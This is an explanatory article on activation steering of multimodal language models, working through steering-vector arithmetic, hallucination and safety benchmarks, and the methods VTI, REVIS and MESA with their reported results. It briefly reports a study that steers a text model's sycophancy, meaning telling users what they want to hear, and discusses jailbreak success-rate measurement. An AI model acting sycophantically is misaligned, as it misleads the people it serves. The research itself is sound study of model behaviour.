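# Activation steering of multimodal language models: from fixed vectors to vectors chosen for each input

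## How steering vectors work in models that read images

Activation steering changes what a language model writes while the model is running. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each stage of its computation it represents every token by a list of numbers, called the token's activation. Steering adds another list of numbers, the steering vector, to some of those activations as the model produces its answer. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with two more familiar ways of adapting a model: fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input. Steering leaves both unchanged, and it is easy to undo because the model returns to its original behavior once the vector is no longer added.

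Researchers developed activation steering on text-only models and then applied it to multimodal language models, which also take images. In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) still counted only a handful of such attempts. Most aim to reduce either object hallucination, where the model mentions or affirms an object that is not in the image, or compliance with harmful requests, which can come partly from the image.

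### From an image to tokens

A language model works on vectors of one fixed length, so an image has to become a row of such vectors before the model can use it. Multimodal models do this with three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each patch. A connector, usually a very small network, converts those vectors to the length the language model expects. The language model then takes the converted patches, followed by the question, as if they were all words. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the design as

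$$V = E(x), \qquad Z = P(V), \qquad p(a \mid x, q) = f(a \mid [Z;\ \mathrm{emb}(q)])$$

where $x$ is the image, $q$ the question and $a$ the answer. $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the connector and $f$ the language model; $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ stands for the question's tokens as vectors, and the square brackets mean that one sequence follows the other.

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that is often used in steering experiments, illustrates the sizes involved. Its encoder divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, which gives 576 visual tokens (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). A short question adds perhaps a dozen more tokens, so nearly all of the input comes from the image. The 7-billion-parameter version has 24 layers in the encoder and 32 in the language model, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). A two-layer connector links the two. *Improved Baselines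 with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced this connector to replace the single linear map of the original LLaVA.

Newer models keep the three parts but connect them in a more complex way. In Qwen3-VL, the connector merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token. The model also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the activations of the first three language-model layers (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Image information therefore enters the language model at several points, which matters when choosing a layer to steer.

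In at least one system, information about the objects in an image is already present in the language model's input. Lee and colleagues tested an extreme case by joining an image encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text-only model of 743 billion, and training only a 50-million-parameter connector between them. The combined system scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions about pictures, when given the images, and 42.3% with the question alone. A linear classifier on the connector's output distinguished an object's patches from the background with an AUC of 0.96 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), and the language model's 78 layers raised that by at most 0.03.

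The same study compared the average image token with the average text token using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity was 0.02 when the tokens entered the language model, 0.46 twelve layers in, and 0.91 at layer 77. This is mildly encouraging for steering, because a direction found on text is more likely to be meaningful for image tokens if the two kinds of token share a space. But the evidence is weak, because one large component common to all tokens would make the two averages similar even if everything else about them differed, and the measurement comes from a single, rather unusual model.

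### The residual stream

Inside the language model, each token has its own running activation, to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. For the token at position $p$,

$$h_{l+1}^{p} = h_{l}^{p} + F_l(h_{l}^{1}, \dots, h_{l}^{p})$$

where $h_l^p$ is the activation going into layer $l$ and $F_l$ is whatever that layer computes. $F_l$ depends on the earlier positions too, because the attention part of a layer moves information from one token to another. That is how something about a patch in the corner of an image gets into the word the model is about to write. Unrolled over all the layers, the equation makes the activation a plain sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

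Because each layer adds its output to a running sum, a vector added after layer 15 stays in that sum unless a later layer cancels it. Every later layer receives the vector as part of its input, and attention can pass its effects on to the tokens that follow. Those layers are not linear, so the final change is not simply the added vector. The arithmetic below gives the exact size of the initial change, but its effect on the text has to be measured by experiment.

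### Subtract, average, add

The usual raw material for a steering vector is a contrast pair: two versions of an input or answer, one showing the wanted behaviour and one the unwanted. Run the model on both and take the activation of a chosen token at a chosen layer each time. The difference between them is

$$z_i = h(X_i^{+}) - h(X_i^{-})$$

for pair number $i$. Then average over $N$ pairs, and during generation add the result to the activations:

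$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Adding this same average to every input is called mean steering, the baseline that more elaborate methods are meant to improve on.

In this example, each activation has two invented numbers instead of thousands, and the aim is to make a model add emoji to its answers. Three pictures each appear once with an emoji-filled answer and once with a plain one.

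| Picture | Emoji answer | Plain answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Harbour | (2, 4) | (1, 4) | (1, 0) |
| Soup | (5, 2) | (2, 3) | (3, −1) |

The three differences average to $v = (2, 0)$. The first number rose in every example, so it stays in the average. The second rose for the dog and fell for the soup, so those changes cancel. The purpose of averaging is to cancel changes that are peculiar to one example. Suppose a new picture has activation (1, 3). With $\alpha = 1$ the steered activation is (3, 3), which looks like the emoji answers in the table. With $\alpha = -1$ it is (−1, 3), which is a push towards plain answers. With $\alpha = 10$ it is (21, 3), which is so far from anything the model produced by itself that there is no reason to expect sensible text. Strengths from different papers are not directly comparable, because (1, 0) at strength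 2 is the same intervention as (2, 0) at strength 1.

The method comes from work on steering text-only models. Activation Addition (2023) used a single pair of prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) instead averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Each pair was the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end. They added the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

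Steering mostly worked. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the hallucination vector raised the average probability of the hallucinating answer from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. Steering worked less well for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the score, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. Panickssery and colleagues also found that large steering strengths made the writing worse, so they limited the range.

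Adding one vector to every activation makes sense only if a concept such as "more emoji" lies in the same direction from any starting activation. The general form of this assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering can work under a weaker version, in which the linear structure is approximate but stable enough to use. They also point out that directions for different concepts overlap, so steering along one may also affect others.

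### The choices that separate one method from another

With the basic operation in place, the methods differ mostly in three respects.

Steering methods differ in where they add the vector. It can go into the vision encoder, before the language model receives any input, into the language model, or into both. *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) steers both, shifting every layer of each. Parekh and colleagues steer a single layer of the language model, 14 or 15 depending on the task, and apply the vector only to the answer's tokens. Middle layers are a common choice. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 and got the largest effect around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

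The success of steering can also depend on which token the contrast pair's activations come from, a choice many papers mention only in passing. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) varied only this choice on three text-only models, with tasks that included emoji-heavy answers, refusals and the mention of a given object. The average success rate was 0.476 with activations from the last token of an instruction, just before the model starts to answer, and 0.198 with activations averaged over a finished answer that displayed the behaviour. Both figures are best cases, since the study kept the highest score over many layers and strengths, but the search was the same for each source, so the gap is worth taking seriously.

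Steering methods also vary in how they obtain the direction. The simplest way is to average differences. Another is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The direction can also come from a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a property in the activations, or from a concept vector, which stands for one recognisable concept such as "woman" or "table". These methods can give different directions even on the same data. For the three differences in the emoji table, the average is (2, 0), but the first principal component, computed in the standard way after subtracting the average, points along (1, −1), because the subtraction removes what the examples have in common and leaves only how they differ. Without that subtraction, the component is close to the average, so a detail that might appear only in a paper's code can determine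 which behaviour is steered.

The third respect is what depends on the input. Write $X$ for the image and question together:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v \qquad\quad h \leftarrow h + \alpha(h)\,v \qquad\quad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, v(X)$$

On the left, direction and strength are both fixed, as in mean steering. In the middle, adaptive strength keeps the direction fixed but computes the strength from the current activation. A probe that switches steering on or off is a simple case of this, with a strength of either zero or some set value. On the right, the vector itself changes with the image and the question, which is the obvious thing to try if good answers to different requests look different. A method can also vary both direction and strength.

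In "input-level" steering, the vector depends on the input, but the model still generates its answer from the original prompt and image. Some of these methods also run the model on altered copies of the prompt, but only to compute the vector.

### Yes-or-no questions: POPE

Almost every paper on object hallucination uses two tests. One is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li, Du and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). It asks about one object at a time, as in "Is there a chair in the image?" Each image gets six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the dataset ("popular"), or from the objects that most often appear with those in the picture ("adversarial"), such as a fork when the picture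 shows a plate. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in the original study, had an accuracy of 88.7% on random objects, 81.4% on popular ones and 74.4% on adversarial ones. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that the full benchmark has 27,000 questions, covering 500 images from each of three datasets and all three ways of choosing absent objects.

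Suppose a model is asked about six objects, three of which are in the image, and answers yes for those three and for one that is absent. Five of its six answers are right, so accuracy is 83%. Three of its four yes answers are correct, so precision is 75%. It found all three real objects, so recall is 100%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is $2 \times 0.75 \times 1 / (0.75 + 1) = 0.86$.

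A model that says yes to every question would get 50% accuracy and still reach an F1 of 67%. MultiModal-GPT, another of the five, did this on the popular questions, and the original LLaVA said yes at least 95% of the time. An F1 score in the high sixties may therefore come from a model that ignores the image, and part of any improvement on POPE may come from the model saying no more often.

### Invented objects in captions: CHAIR

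CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) examines free descriptions instead. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined it in two versions:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

Lower is better for both scores. Their example is a caption about a woman on a cell phone who is "sitting on a bench", though the photograph contains no bench. The caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, so the per-object score is 1/3 and the per-sentence score is 1. If a second caption mentions only the woman and her phone, the scores over the pair are 1/5 and 1/2. The scores cover only 80 kinds of everyday object, using a list of synonyms to match words to kinds. They don't penalize a caption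 for inventing an object outside these kinds, such as a hat, or for getting a dog's colour wrong.

In 2018, the per-sentence score was applied to one-line captions. Today it is applied to whole descriptions, which can run to a paragraph, and one invented object marks the entire description as hallucinated. The prompt's wording and the description's length therefore strongly affect the score. When Li and colleagues prompted LLaVA for "a short caption", 32.7% of its captions contained an invented object. When they prompted it for "a brief description", 62.7% did, and the per-object score rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses a third instruction, which asks for detail and allows 512 tokens. A steering vector that made a model terse would improve both scores without making it identify objects more accurately. Papers can address this by also reporting recall, the share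 of the real objects that the description mentions, as Liu and colleagues do.

### Harmful requests: MM-SafetyBench and attack success rate

*MM-SafetyBench* (2023) is the common test set for safety. It has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, including fraud, hate speech and financial advice. Each question is paired with three images, making 5,040 question-image pairs. One image is a generated picture of the question's sensitive phrase, one shows the phrase as printed words, and one combines the two. The accompanying text refers to the image instead of stating the phrase.

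The main score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. If a model answers 7 of 20 requests, refuses 10 and misunderstands 3, its attack success rate is 7/20, or 35%. The 3 misunderstood requests count as safe, so a model can get a low rate by misreading images. The benchmark therefore also includes a refusal rate, which is 10/20, or 50%, in this example.

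The definition of "success" varies by scenario. For fraud or malware, it means the model produces harmful content. For the two political scenarios, it means the model expresses any opinion, and for legal, financial and health questions, it means the model leaves out a disclaimer and a warning about risk. On images that contain both a picture and printed text, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a success rate of 77% for illegal activity and 100% for financial advice. An average over all 13 scenarios mixes dangerous answers with missing disclaimers, so a vector that made a model recommend a professional could lower the average considerably without reducing the dangerous answers.

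### Scores that do not travel

Two papers that both report "attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench" may have measured different things. The original work used GPT-4 to judge the replies. Parekh and colleagues left out the 149 questions on government decisions, used the remaining 1,531, and scored each reply by the probability of "unsafe" that another model, Llama Guard, assigned to it. Their unsafe score is not directly comparable to an attack success rate.

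Work on text-only models has shown that the choice of judge alone can decide the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored attacks that put harmful requests into less widely used languages. Matching keywords in the replies gave a mean success rate of 96.0%, while using a language model as judge gave 2.7%. This case is extreme, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) traces the general problem to evaluators that define success differently. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) notes that the number of tokens a model may generate also affects the success rate, and that the field has no agreed standard for this number.

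Hallucination scores can be computed without a judge of this sort, but they depend on how the model chooses its words. Rohrbach and colleagues found that the share of one captioning model's captions with an invented object rose from 10.8% to 12.2% when they changed only the width of the search for the next word. Many published improvements are no larger than that. Scores also depend on the model. The original LLaVA scored close to chance on POPE, while Liu and colleagues measured 79.8% accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 before any steering. Comparing a steered score with a score from another paper therefore shows very little, and the useful comparison is with the same model's unsteered score under the same instruction, length limit and judge.

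## Principal-component directions against hallucination: Visual and Textual Intervention

The 79.8% POPE accuracy for unsteered LLaVA-1.5 comes from tests of a steering method called Visual and Textual Intervention (VTI). VTI adds one set of vectors inside the vision encoder and another inside the language model, and both sets stay fixed across images and questions. Liu, Ye and Zou (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, describe the conference version, which differs in a few details from their 2024 preprint. Other researchers have since used VTI as a baseline, and some of their results are unfavorable to it.

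### Unstable image features

A photograph of a kitchen with a little noise added still shows the same kitchen, so a good vision encoder should produce nearly the same features for both versions. To test this, Liu and colleagues made 50 noisy or partly masked copies of each image and measured how much the encoder's features varied across them. Most features hardly changed, but about 15% varied a lot.

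They then averaged the features over the copies and gave the language model the average. As they averaged over more copies, fewer captions contained an invented object, with both kinds of noise. Noise alone tended to increase hallucination, so the benefit must come from the averaging.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the language model hallucinates because it is too sensitive to the unstable features. The experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because averaging changes every feature and they did not try averaging only the unstable 15%.

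Averaging also works poorly in practice because the encoder has to process every copy and the average loses detail. A linear classifier using averaged features recognised only about 62% of images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. VTI is meant to work out the effect of averaging once, in advance, and then add it to any new image as a vector. In the same test, the vector reduced accuracy much less than averaging did.

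### How VTI builds its two vectors

For the visual vector, take an example image $v$ and mask it at random $m = 50$ times. Run each masked copy $C_i(v)$ through the encoder, average the activations at each layer $l$ and patch position $t$, and subtract the activation of the original image:

$$\Delta^{v}_{l,t} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h_{l,t}^{C_i(v)} - h_{l,t}^{v}$$

This difference still depends heavily on what the picture shows, so VTI repeats the calculation for $N$ images and keeps only the first principal component of the $N$ differences, $d^{\text{vision}}_{l,t}$. During use, it multiplies the component for each encoder layer and position by a strength $\alpha$ and adds the result there. LLaVA-1.5, with 24 encoder layers and 576 patches, needs nearly 14,000 separate vectors.

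Liu and colleagues describe the copies as mildly corrupted but give a mask ratio of 0.99, which seems inconsistent. Their opening experiment used ratios of 0.1 and 0.3. A ratio of 0.99 would leave about 6 of the 576 patches visible. Unless 0.99 is the share of patches they kept, the visual vector measures the difference between a picture and an almost blank one, which is quite different from smoothing.

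The textual vector comes from pairs of captions for the same image, a true caption $x$ and a hallucinated one $\tilde{x}$. GPT-3.5 lists objects that often appear alongside those in the true caption, and LLaVA-1.5 then writes a description that includes one of them, plus one object from a list of uncertain ones. The language model processes the image with each caption in turn. VTI takes the activation of the last token at each layer and subtracts:

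$$\Delta^{x}_{l} = h_{l}(v, x) - h_{l}(v, \tilde{x})$$

The first principal component over all the pairs is $d^{\text{text}}_{l}$, a single vector per layer. VTI adds the corresponding vector, with strength $\beta$, at every layer of the language model.

The published example pair describes a photograph of a young man sitting on a pile of luggage. The false caption mentions another passenger with a water bottle and includes speculation about why a man is smiling. It is about 75 words long, compared with 130 for the true caption. Subtracting one from the other therefore captures differences in length and phrasing as well as truth. Combining many pairs removes differences that vary from pair to pair but keeps consistent ones. If false captions are usually shorter, the textual vector will carry some information about length.

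The preprint gives the number of examples as 50, but the conference paper gives 50 in two places and 80 in a third. All the images come from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. VTI uses the resulting vectors unchanged on every benchmark.

### What the first principal component keeps

For differences $z_1, \dots, z_N$, the first principal component is the direction of length 1 along which the differences are largest overall:

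$$u = \arg\max_{\|u\| = 1} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(u \cdot (z_i - c)\big)^2$$

Standard principal component analysis centres the data, so $c$ is the average of the differences. In the uncentred version, $c$ is zero. This choice can change the answer completely, as in the emoji example.

Suppose three images give the differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3.2, 0). The first number is about 3 every time, so that is the effect the images share. The second is positive for one image, negative for another and zero for the third. Without centring, the squares sum to 9 + 9 + 10.24 = 28.24 along the first axis and 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 along the second. The cross-products cancel, so the best direction is along the axis with the larger sum, which is (1, 0), the shared effect.

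Centring the data subtracts the average, (3.07, 0), and leaves (−0.07, 1), (−0.07, −1) and (0.13, 0). The squares now sum to about 0.03 along the first axis and still to 2 along the second, so the first principal component is (0, 1). Centring has removed the shared effect, and a vector along (0, 1) would push every new image in a direction in which the three examples differed.

The sign of the direction is also ambiguous, because $u$ and $-u$ fit the data equally well. If one reduces hallucination, the other may increase it. The obvious rule is to choose the sign that agrees with the average difference. This selects (1, 0) over (−1, 0) in the uncentred case, but it does not determine the sign in the centred case, because the average has no component along (0, 1).

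Liu and colleagues do not state in either the preprint or the conference paper whether they centre the differences or how they choose the direction's sign. Their stated purpose is to keep the main change that feature averaging produces, which requires leaving the differences uncentred or doing something equivalent.

Liu and colleagues compared principal components with simple averaging on MMHAL-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images. The unsteered model hallucinated on 61.5% of them. Steering reduced the rate to 51.0% with either one or three components, and to 58.0% with a simple average. The average did worse than the components by only six or seven questions, but any gap is surprising, because the average and the uncentred component point in almost the same direction when the shared effect is strong. The gap may come from a difference in length. A principal component has length 1 by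 construction, while an average's length depends on the data, so the same steering strength changes the activations by a different amount. Liu and colleagues do not report retuning the strength for the average.

### Results on LLaVA-1.5

Liu and colleagues generated captions for 500 COCO images and scored them with CHAIR.

| LLaVA-1.5 | Captions with an invented object (%) | Invented objects among those mentioned (%) | Recall (%) | Average length |
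|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 51.0 | 15.2 | 75.2 | 102.2 |
| Visual vector only | 43.2 | 12.7 | 78.6 | 93.4 |
| Textual vector only | 41.0 | 12.9 | 78.3 | 92.2 |
| Both | 35.8 | 11.1 | 76.8 | 93.8 |

With 500 images, chance alone can move the scores in the first column by about two points either way. The fall from 51.0% to 35.8% is much larger than that, and each vector clearly helps on its own. The data don't support the more specific claim that the visual vector is better at one kind of CHAIR score and the textual vector at the other. VTI also did better than VCD (51.0%) and OPERA (47.0%), two methods that change how the model chooses its next word. Captions became about 8% shorter, but recall rose slightly, so the model was not simply leaving objects out.

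The settings behind these numbers are less clear than they should be. Liu and colleagues searched for strengths between 0.1 and 1.0 and do not mention using a separate set of images for the search. For the caption test, the conference paper lists a strength of 0.4 for both vectors, while the preprint lists 0.2 for the visual vector and 0.4 for the textual one. Both versions report identical scores, so at least one description must be wrong. In a separate experiment that varied both strengths, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 57.4% without steering to 21.8% with both strengths at 0.8. The 57.4% is six points higher than the unsteered figure in the table.

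With VTI, accuracy on POPE, averaged over the three kinds of absent object, rose from 79.8% to 86.5%. On the random-object questions, precision rose from 88.8% to 94.4% and recall from 76.8% to 84.0%, which means that the share of "yes" answers rose from about 43% to 45%. The model therefore did not improve by answering "no" more often. At least in this experiment, VTI made it better both at recognizing objects that were present and at rejecting those that were absent.

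MMHAL-Bench covers other errors too, such as wrong counts, colours and positions. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6, and any rating below 3 counts as a hallucination. VTI raised the average rating from 1.99 to 2.90. The largest gains were on questions about objects that are not in the image (1.08 to 2.42) and on descriptions of the whole image (1.17 to 2.42), though each of the eight question types has only 12 questions. VTI's lead over VCD, which averaged 2.69, is modest.

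Liu and colleagues also found that the visual vector made the encoder's features vary less under all five kinds of image corruption they tried. When a token gathers information, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention. The textual vector shifted the generated words' attention from other text toward the image tokens, which fits the idea that this vector makes the model rely more on the picture. But attention weights are an imperfect guide to what a model uses, and this result does not show that the shift in attention caused the drop in hallucination.

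### Independent measurements of the same method

Zhang, Wang and colleagues later tested VTI on LLaVA-1.5 as a baseline for their own method in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026), and Wu, Shi and colleagues did the same in *REVIS* (2026). The POPE figures below are averages over the three kinds of absent object.

| Measured by | POPE accuracy, unsteered | POPE accuracy, VTI | Captions with an invented object, unsteered | Captions with an invented object, VTI |
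|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 79.8 | 86.5 | 51.0 | 35.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 81.4 | 85.8 | 48.8 | 40.7 |
| Wu and colleagues | 85.6 | 84.9 | 54.0 | 35.0 |

The three steered POPE scores lie within two points of each other, while the unsteered ones are almost six points apart. How much VTI appears to help on POPE therefore depends mostly on how well the unsteered model did, and with the stronger baseline VTI made accuracy slightly worse. Wu and colleagues told the model to answer yes or no and always took its most probable next word. Liu and colleagues asked only whether the object was in the image and by default used beam search, which keeps several candidate answers at once. Either difference could have affected the scores.

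VTI did improve results in Zhang and colleagues' test, but largely by making the model answer "no" more often. On random-object questions, precision rose from 86.8% to 96.2% while recall fell from 90.9% to 78.5%.

The result for captions is better supported, since all three groups found a substantial drop in the share of captions containing an invented object. But Wu and colleagues found that the share of invented objects among all objects mentioned barely fell, from 15.8% to 15.6%. Fewer captions contained an invented object probably because the captions mentioned fewer objects overall.

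### The cost to general ability

A fixed vector acts on every request, including those where hallucination is not a problem. Wu and colleagues measured the side effects with MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions that combine skills such as recognition, reading text in images, knowledge and maths. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model than LLaVA-1.5, VTI lowered the share of short captions with an invented object from 14% to 9%, but it also lowered the MM-Vet score from 70.2 to 56.4.

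The loss was uneven across skills. The score for generating text fell from 59.0 to 37.8 and the score for knowledge fell from 58.6 to 39.9, while the score for maths rose from 72.7 to 76.9. On the older LLaVA-1.5, the total fell only from 35.9 to 32.9. When Wu and colleagues allowed captions of up to 512 tokens instead of 64, VTI no longer helped Qwen2.5-VL. With VTI, 35% of its captions contained an invented object, compared with 31% without steering.

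The reported size of the loss may be unreliable, because Wu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and do not report the strengths they used for VTI. They also describe VTI's textual vector as an average of differences, whereas Liu and colleagues take a principal component. A badly chosen strength could greatly reduce performance on a model for which nobody had tuned the method. The need to tune a fixed vector for every new model would still be a practical weakness.

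### REVIS: projecting out language habits

Wu and colleagues attribute the damage to "entanglement", by which they mean that the steering vector mixes information from the image with the model's tendency to guess from text alone. They designed their method, REVIS, to separate the two.

It starts with 100 images, each with a true and a false caption. The model processes each caption with or without the image, and REVIS records the activation of the final token. Two differences matter:

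$$v_{\text{raw}} = \mathbb{E}\big[h(\text{image, true}) - h(\text{no image, true})\big]$$

$$v_{\text{prior}} = \mathbb{E}\big[h(\text{no image, false}) - h(\text{no image, refusal})\big]$$

The raw visual vector is the difference between the model's activations on a true caption with and without its picture, so it should capture what the picture contributes. The language-prior vector is computed without a picture, as the difference between activations on a false description and on a refusal such as "I don't see any image here". This difference is taken to represent the model's tendency to make things up.

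Wu and colleagues report that the two vectors point in similar directions in the deeper layers. Adding the raw visual vector would then strengthen guessing too. They remove the overlap by orthogonal projection, which subtracts from one vector the part that lies along the other:

$$v_{\text{vis}} = v_{\text{raw}} - \frac{v_{\text{raw}} \cdot v_{\text{prior}}}{\|v_{\text{prior}}\|^2}\, v_{\text{prior}}$$

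For example, if $v_{\text{raw}} = (4, 2)$ and $v_{\text{prior}} = (1, 1)$, their dot product is 6 and the squared length of $v_{\text{prior}}$ is 2, so the fraction is 3 and the result is (4, 2) − 3 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). This vector is at right angles to $v_{\text{prior}}$. Its length is 1.4, down from 4.5 for $v_{\text{raw}}$, because the two starting vectors were nearly parallel.

That shortening complicates the main evidence for the method. With the raw vector, performance deteriorated above a strength of 0.5, and near 0.7 the model collapsed into empty or endlessly repeating output. (CHAIR fell to zero there because a caption with no content contains no invented objects.) The projected vector worked at a strength of 1.6. But in the toy example, 1.6 times the projected vector is a smaller push than 0.7 times the raw one (2.3 against 3.1). Wu and colleagues do not report the lengths of their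 vectors, so it is hard to tell how much of the stability comes from the new direction and how much from a smaller push.

REVIS also differs from VTI in steering only one layer and only some tokens. It uses yes-or-no questions about another 100 images to choose the deepest layer where activations from correct answers align better with $v_{\text{vis}}$ than activations from wrong answers do. For each new token, REVIS computes a risk score, $R(h) = -\cos(h, v_{\text{vis}})$, and adds the vector only when the score exceeds a threshold set from correct answers. This gate makes REVIS a simple case of adaptive strength.

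Wu and colleagues tested the method on 100 images for captions and on MM-Vet for general ability.

| Model | Score | Unsteered | VTI | REVIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Captions with an invented object (%) | 31 | 35 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MM-Vet | 70.2 | 56.4 | 72.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Captions with an invented object (%) | 30 | 29 | 26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | MM-Vet | 47.0 | 43.4 | 47.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Captions with an invented object (%) | 54 | 35 | 30 |
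| LLaVA-1.5 | MM-Vet | 35.9 | 32.9 | 33.5 |

REVIS avoids the loss of general ability on Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, but not on LLaVA-1.5, where the MM-Vet score falls by 2.4 points, not much less than VTI's 3.0. Wu and colleagues nevertheless call that score stable. The caption improvement on Qwen2.5-VL is six captions out of 100, and the share of invented objects among those mentioned stayed at about 8%. Raising the strength in steps from 1.0 to 2.0 gave caption hallucination rates of 27, 26, 29, 25, 30 and 29%, which looks more like noise around a small improvement than a curve with a best point at 1.6. POPE is better evidence because it has thousands of questions. On it, Qwen2.5-VL's average accuracy rose from 88.2% to 90.0%, and its recall from 79.8% to 86.4%.

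On some models, the gate matters as much as the projection. Without the gate, LLaVA-1.5 collapsed under strong steering even with the projected vector. It wrote two full sentences about a ribbon-cutting ceremony, broke off in the third and then repeated the word "until". Removing the gate from Qwen2.5-VL made almost no difference. Performance can also be just as sensitive to the choice of layer. Moving the intervention one layer deeper in LLaVA-1.5 cut the MM-Vet score from 33.5 to 12.3.

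The language-prior vector has a weakness similar to the one in VTI's caption pairs. It contrasts a full description with a one-sentence refusal drawn from a pool of five. The difference between them must contain a lot besides the habit of guessing, including text length, and the projection removes all of it.

### Captions that end early

Zhang and colleagues also blame entangled vectors, but for a different side effect, shorter captions. In their test on 1,000 images, VTI cut LLaVA-1.5's average caption length from 98.7 to 80.3 and Qwen-VL's from 82.4 to 70.1. Liu and colleagues found much less shortening, probably because they chose steering strengths that kept caption lengths similar. Zhang and colleagues varied the strength and found that hallucination and caption length fell together.

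To see why, they looked at the end token, which stops the text when the model produces it. They fed the steered and unsteered models the same fixed captions and recorded at each step the gap between the best ordinary token and the end token:

$$\text{margin}_t = \max_{y \neq \text{end}} z_t(y) - z_t(\text{end})$$

Here $z_t(y)$ is the score the model gives to token $y$ at step $t$. If the best ordinary word scores 9 and the end token 4, the margin is 5. A smaller margin means the model is closer to stopping. VTI lowered the margin throughout the caption. Since invented objects tend to accumulate as a description goes on, stopping earlier reduces hallucination whether or not the model becomes more accurate. Stopping earlier could also explain part of the drop in MM-Vet performance, where the score for generating text fell most.

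Early stopping is unlikely to explain all of VTI's reduction in hallucination. Wu and colleagues ran a test with captions capped at 64 tokens, which leaves less room for differences in length, and VTI still reduced hallucination on Qwen2.5-VL. Cutting unsteered captions to the steered length and scoring them again would test this directly, but none of these papers reports doing so.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the random noise and masking used to compute the steering vector. Randomly damaging an image changes everything about the model's output, including when it stops, so the resulting difference is not specific to hallucination. This explanation only partly fits VTI. VTI uses masking to compute its visual vector, which acts in the encoder. Its textual vector is computed from caption pairs and acts in the language model, which scores the end token.

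Their repair, called MESA, replaces random damage with a learned one. A small two-layer network takes the visual tokens and outputs a perturbation $\delta$ of limited size to add to them. The multimodal model itself stays frozen. Training pursues two aims, both expressed with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k} w_k\, D\big(P_{\delta} \,\|\, P_{k}\big) + D\big(P_{\delta} \,\|\, P_{\text{orig}}\big)$$

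$P_\delta$ is the model's distribution over the next token when it receives the perturbed image. $P_k$ is its distribution under one of five forms of damage: noise, masking, blur, shuffled image pieces or no image. $P_{\text{orig}}$ is its distribution for the intact image. The first term moves $P_\delta$ towards $P_k$. The second keeps $P_\delta$ close to $P_{\text{orig}}$, but leaves out the few most probable tokens because hallucinated words usually appear among them. The weights $w_k$ are larger for the kinds of damage that change the output most.

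After training, MESA subtracts the perturbed activations from the original ones at each layer, takes the first principal component of these differences over many images, and adds it at every layer of the language model. The resulting vector then works like VTI's textual vector.

On LLaVA-1.5, MESA lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 48.8% to 31.0%, compared with 40.7% for VTI, and the average length stayed at 93.5. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, VTI and MESA reduced hallucinated descriptions by similar amounts, from 36.4% to 28.1% and 27.4% respectively. But coverage of the real objects fell from 50.9% to 47.6% with VTI and only to 50.4% with MESA. MESA still shortened captions by roughly 8 to 10% when the model sampled its words instead of always taking the most probable one.

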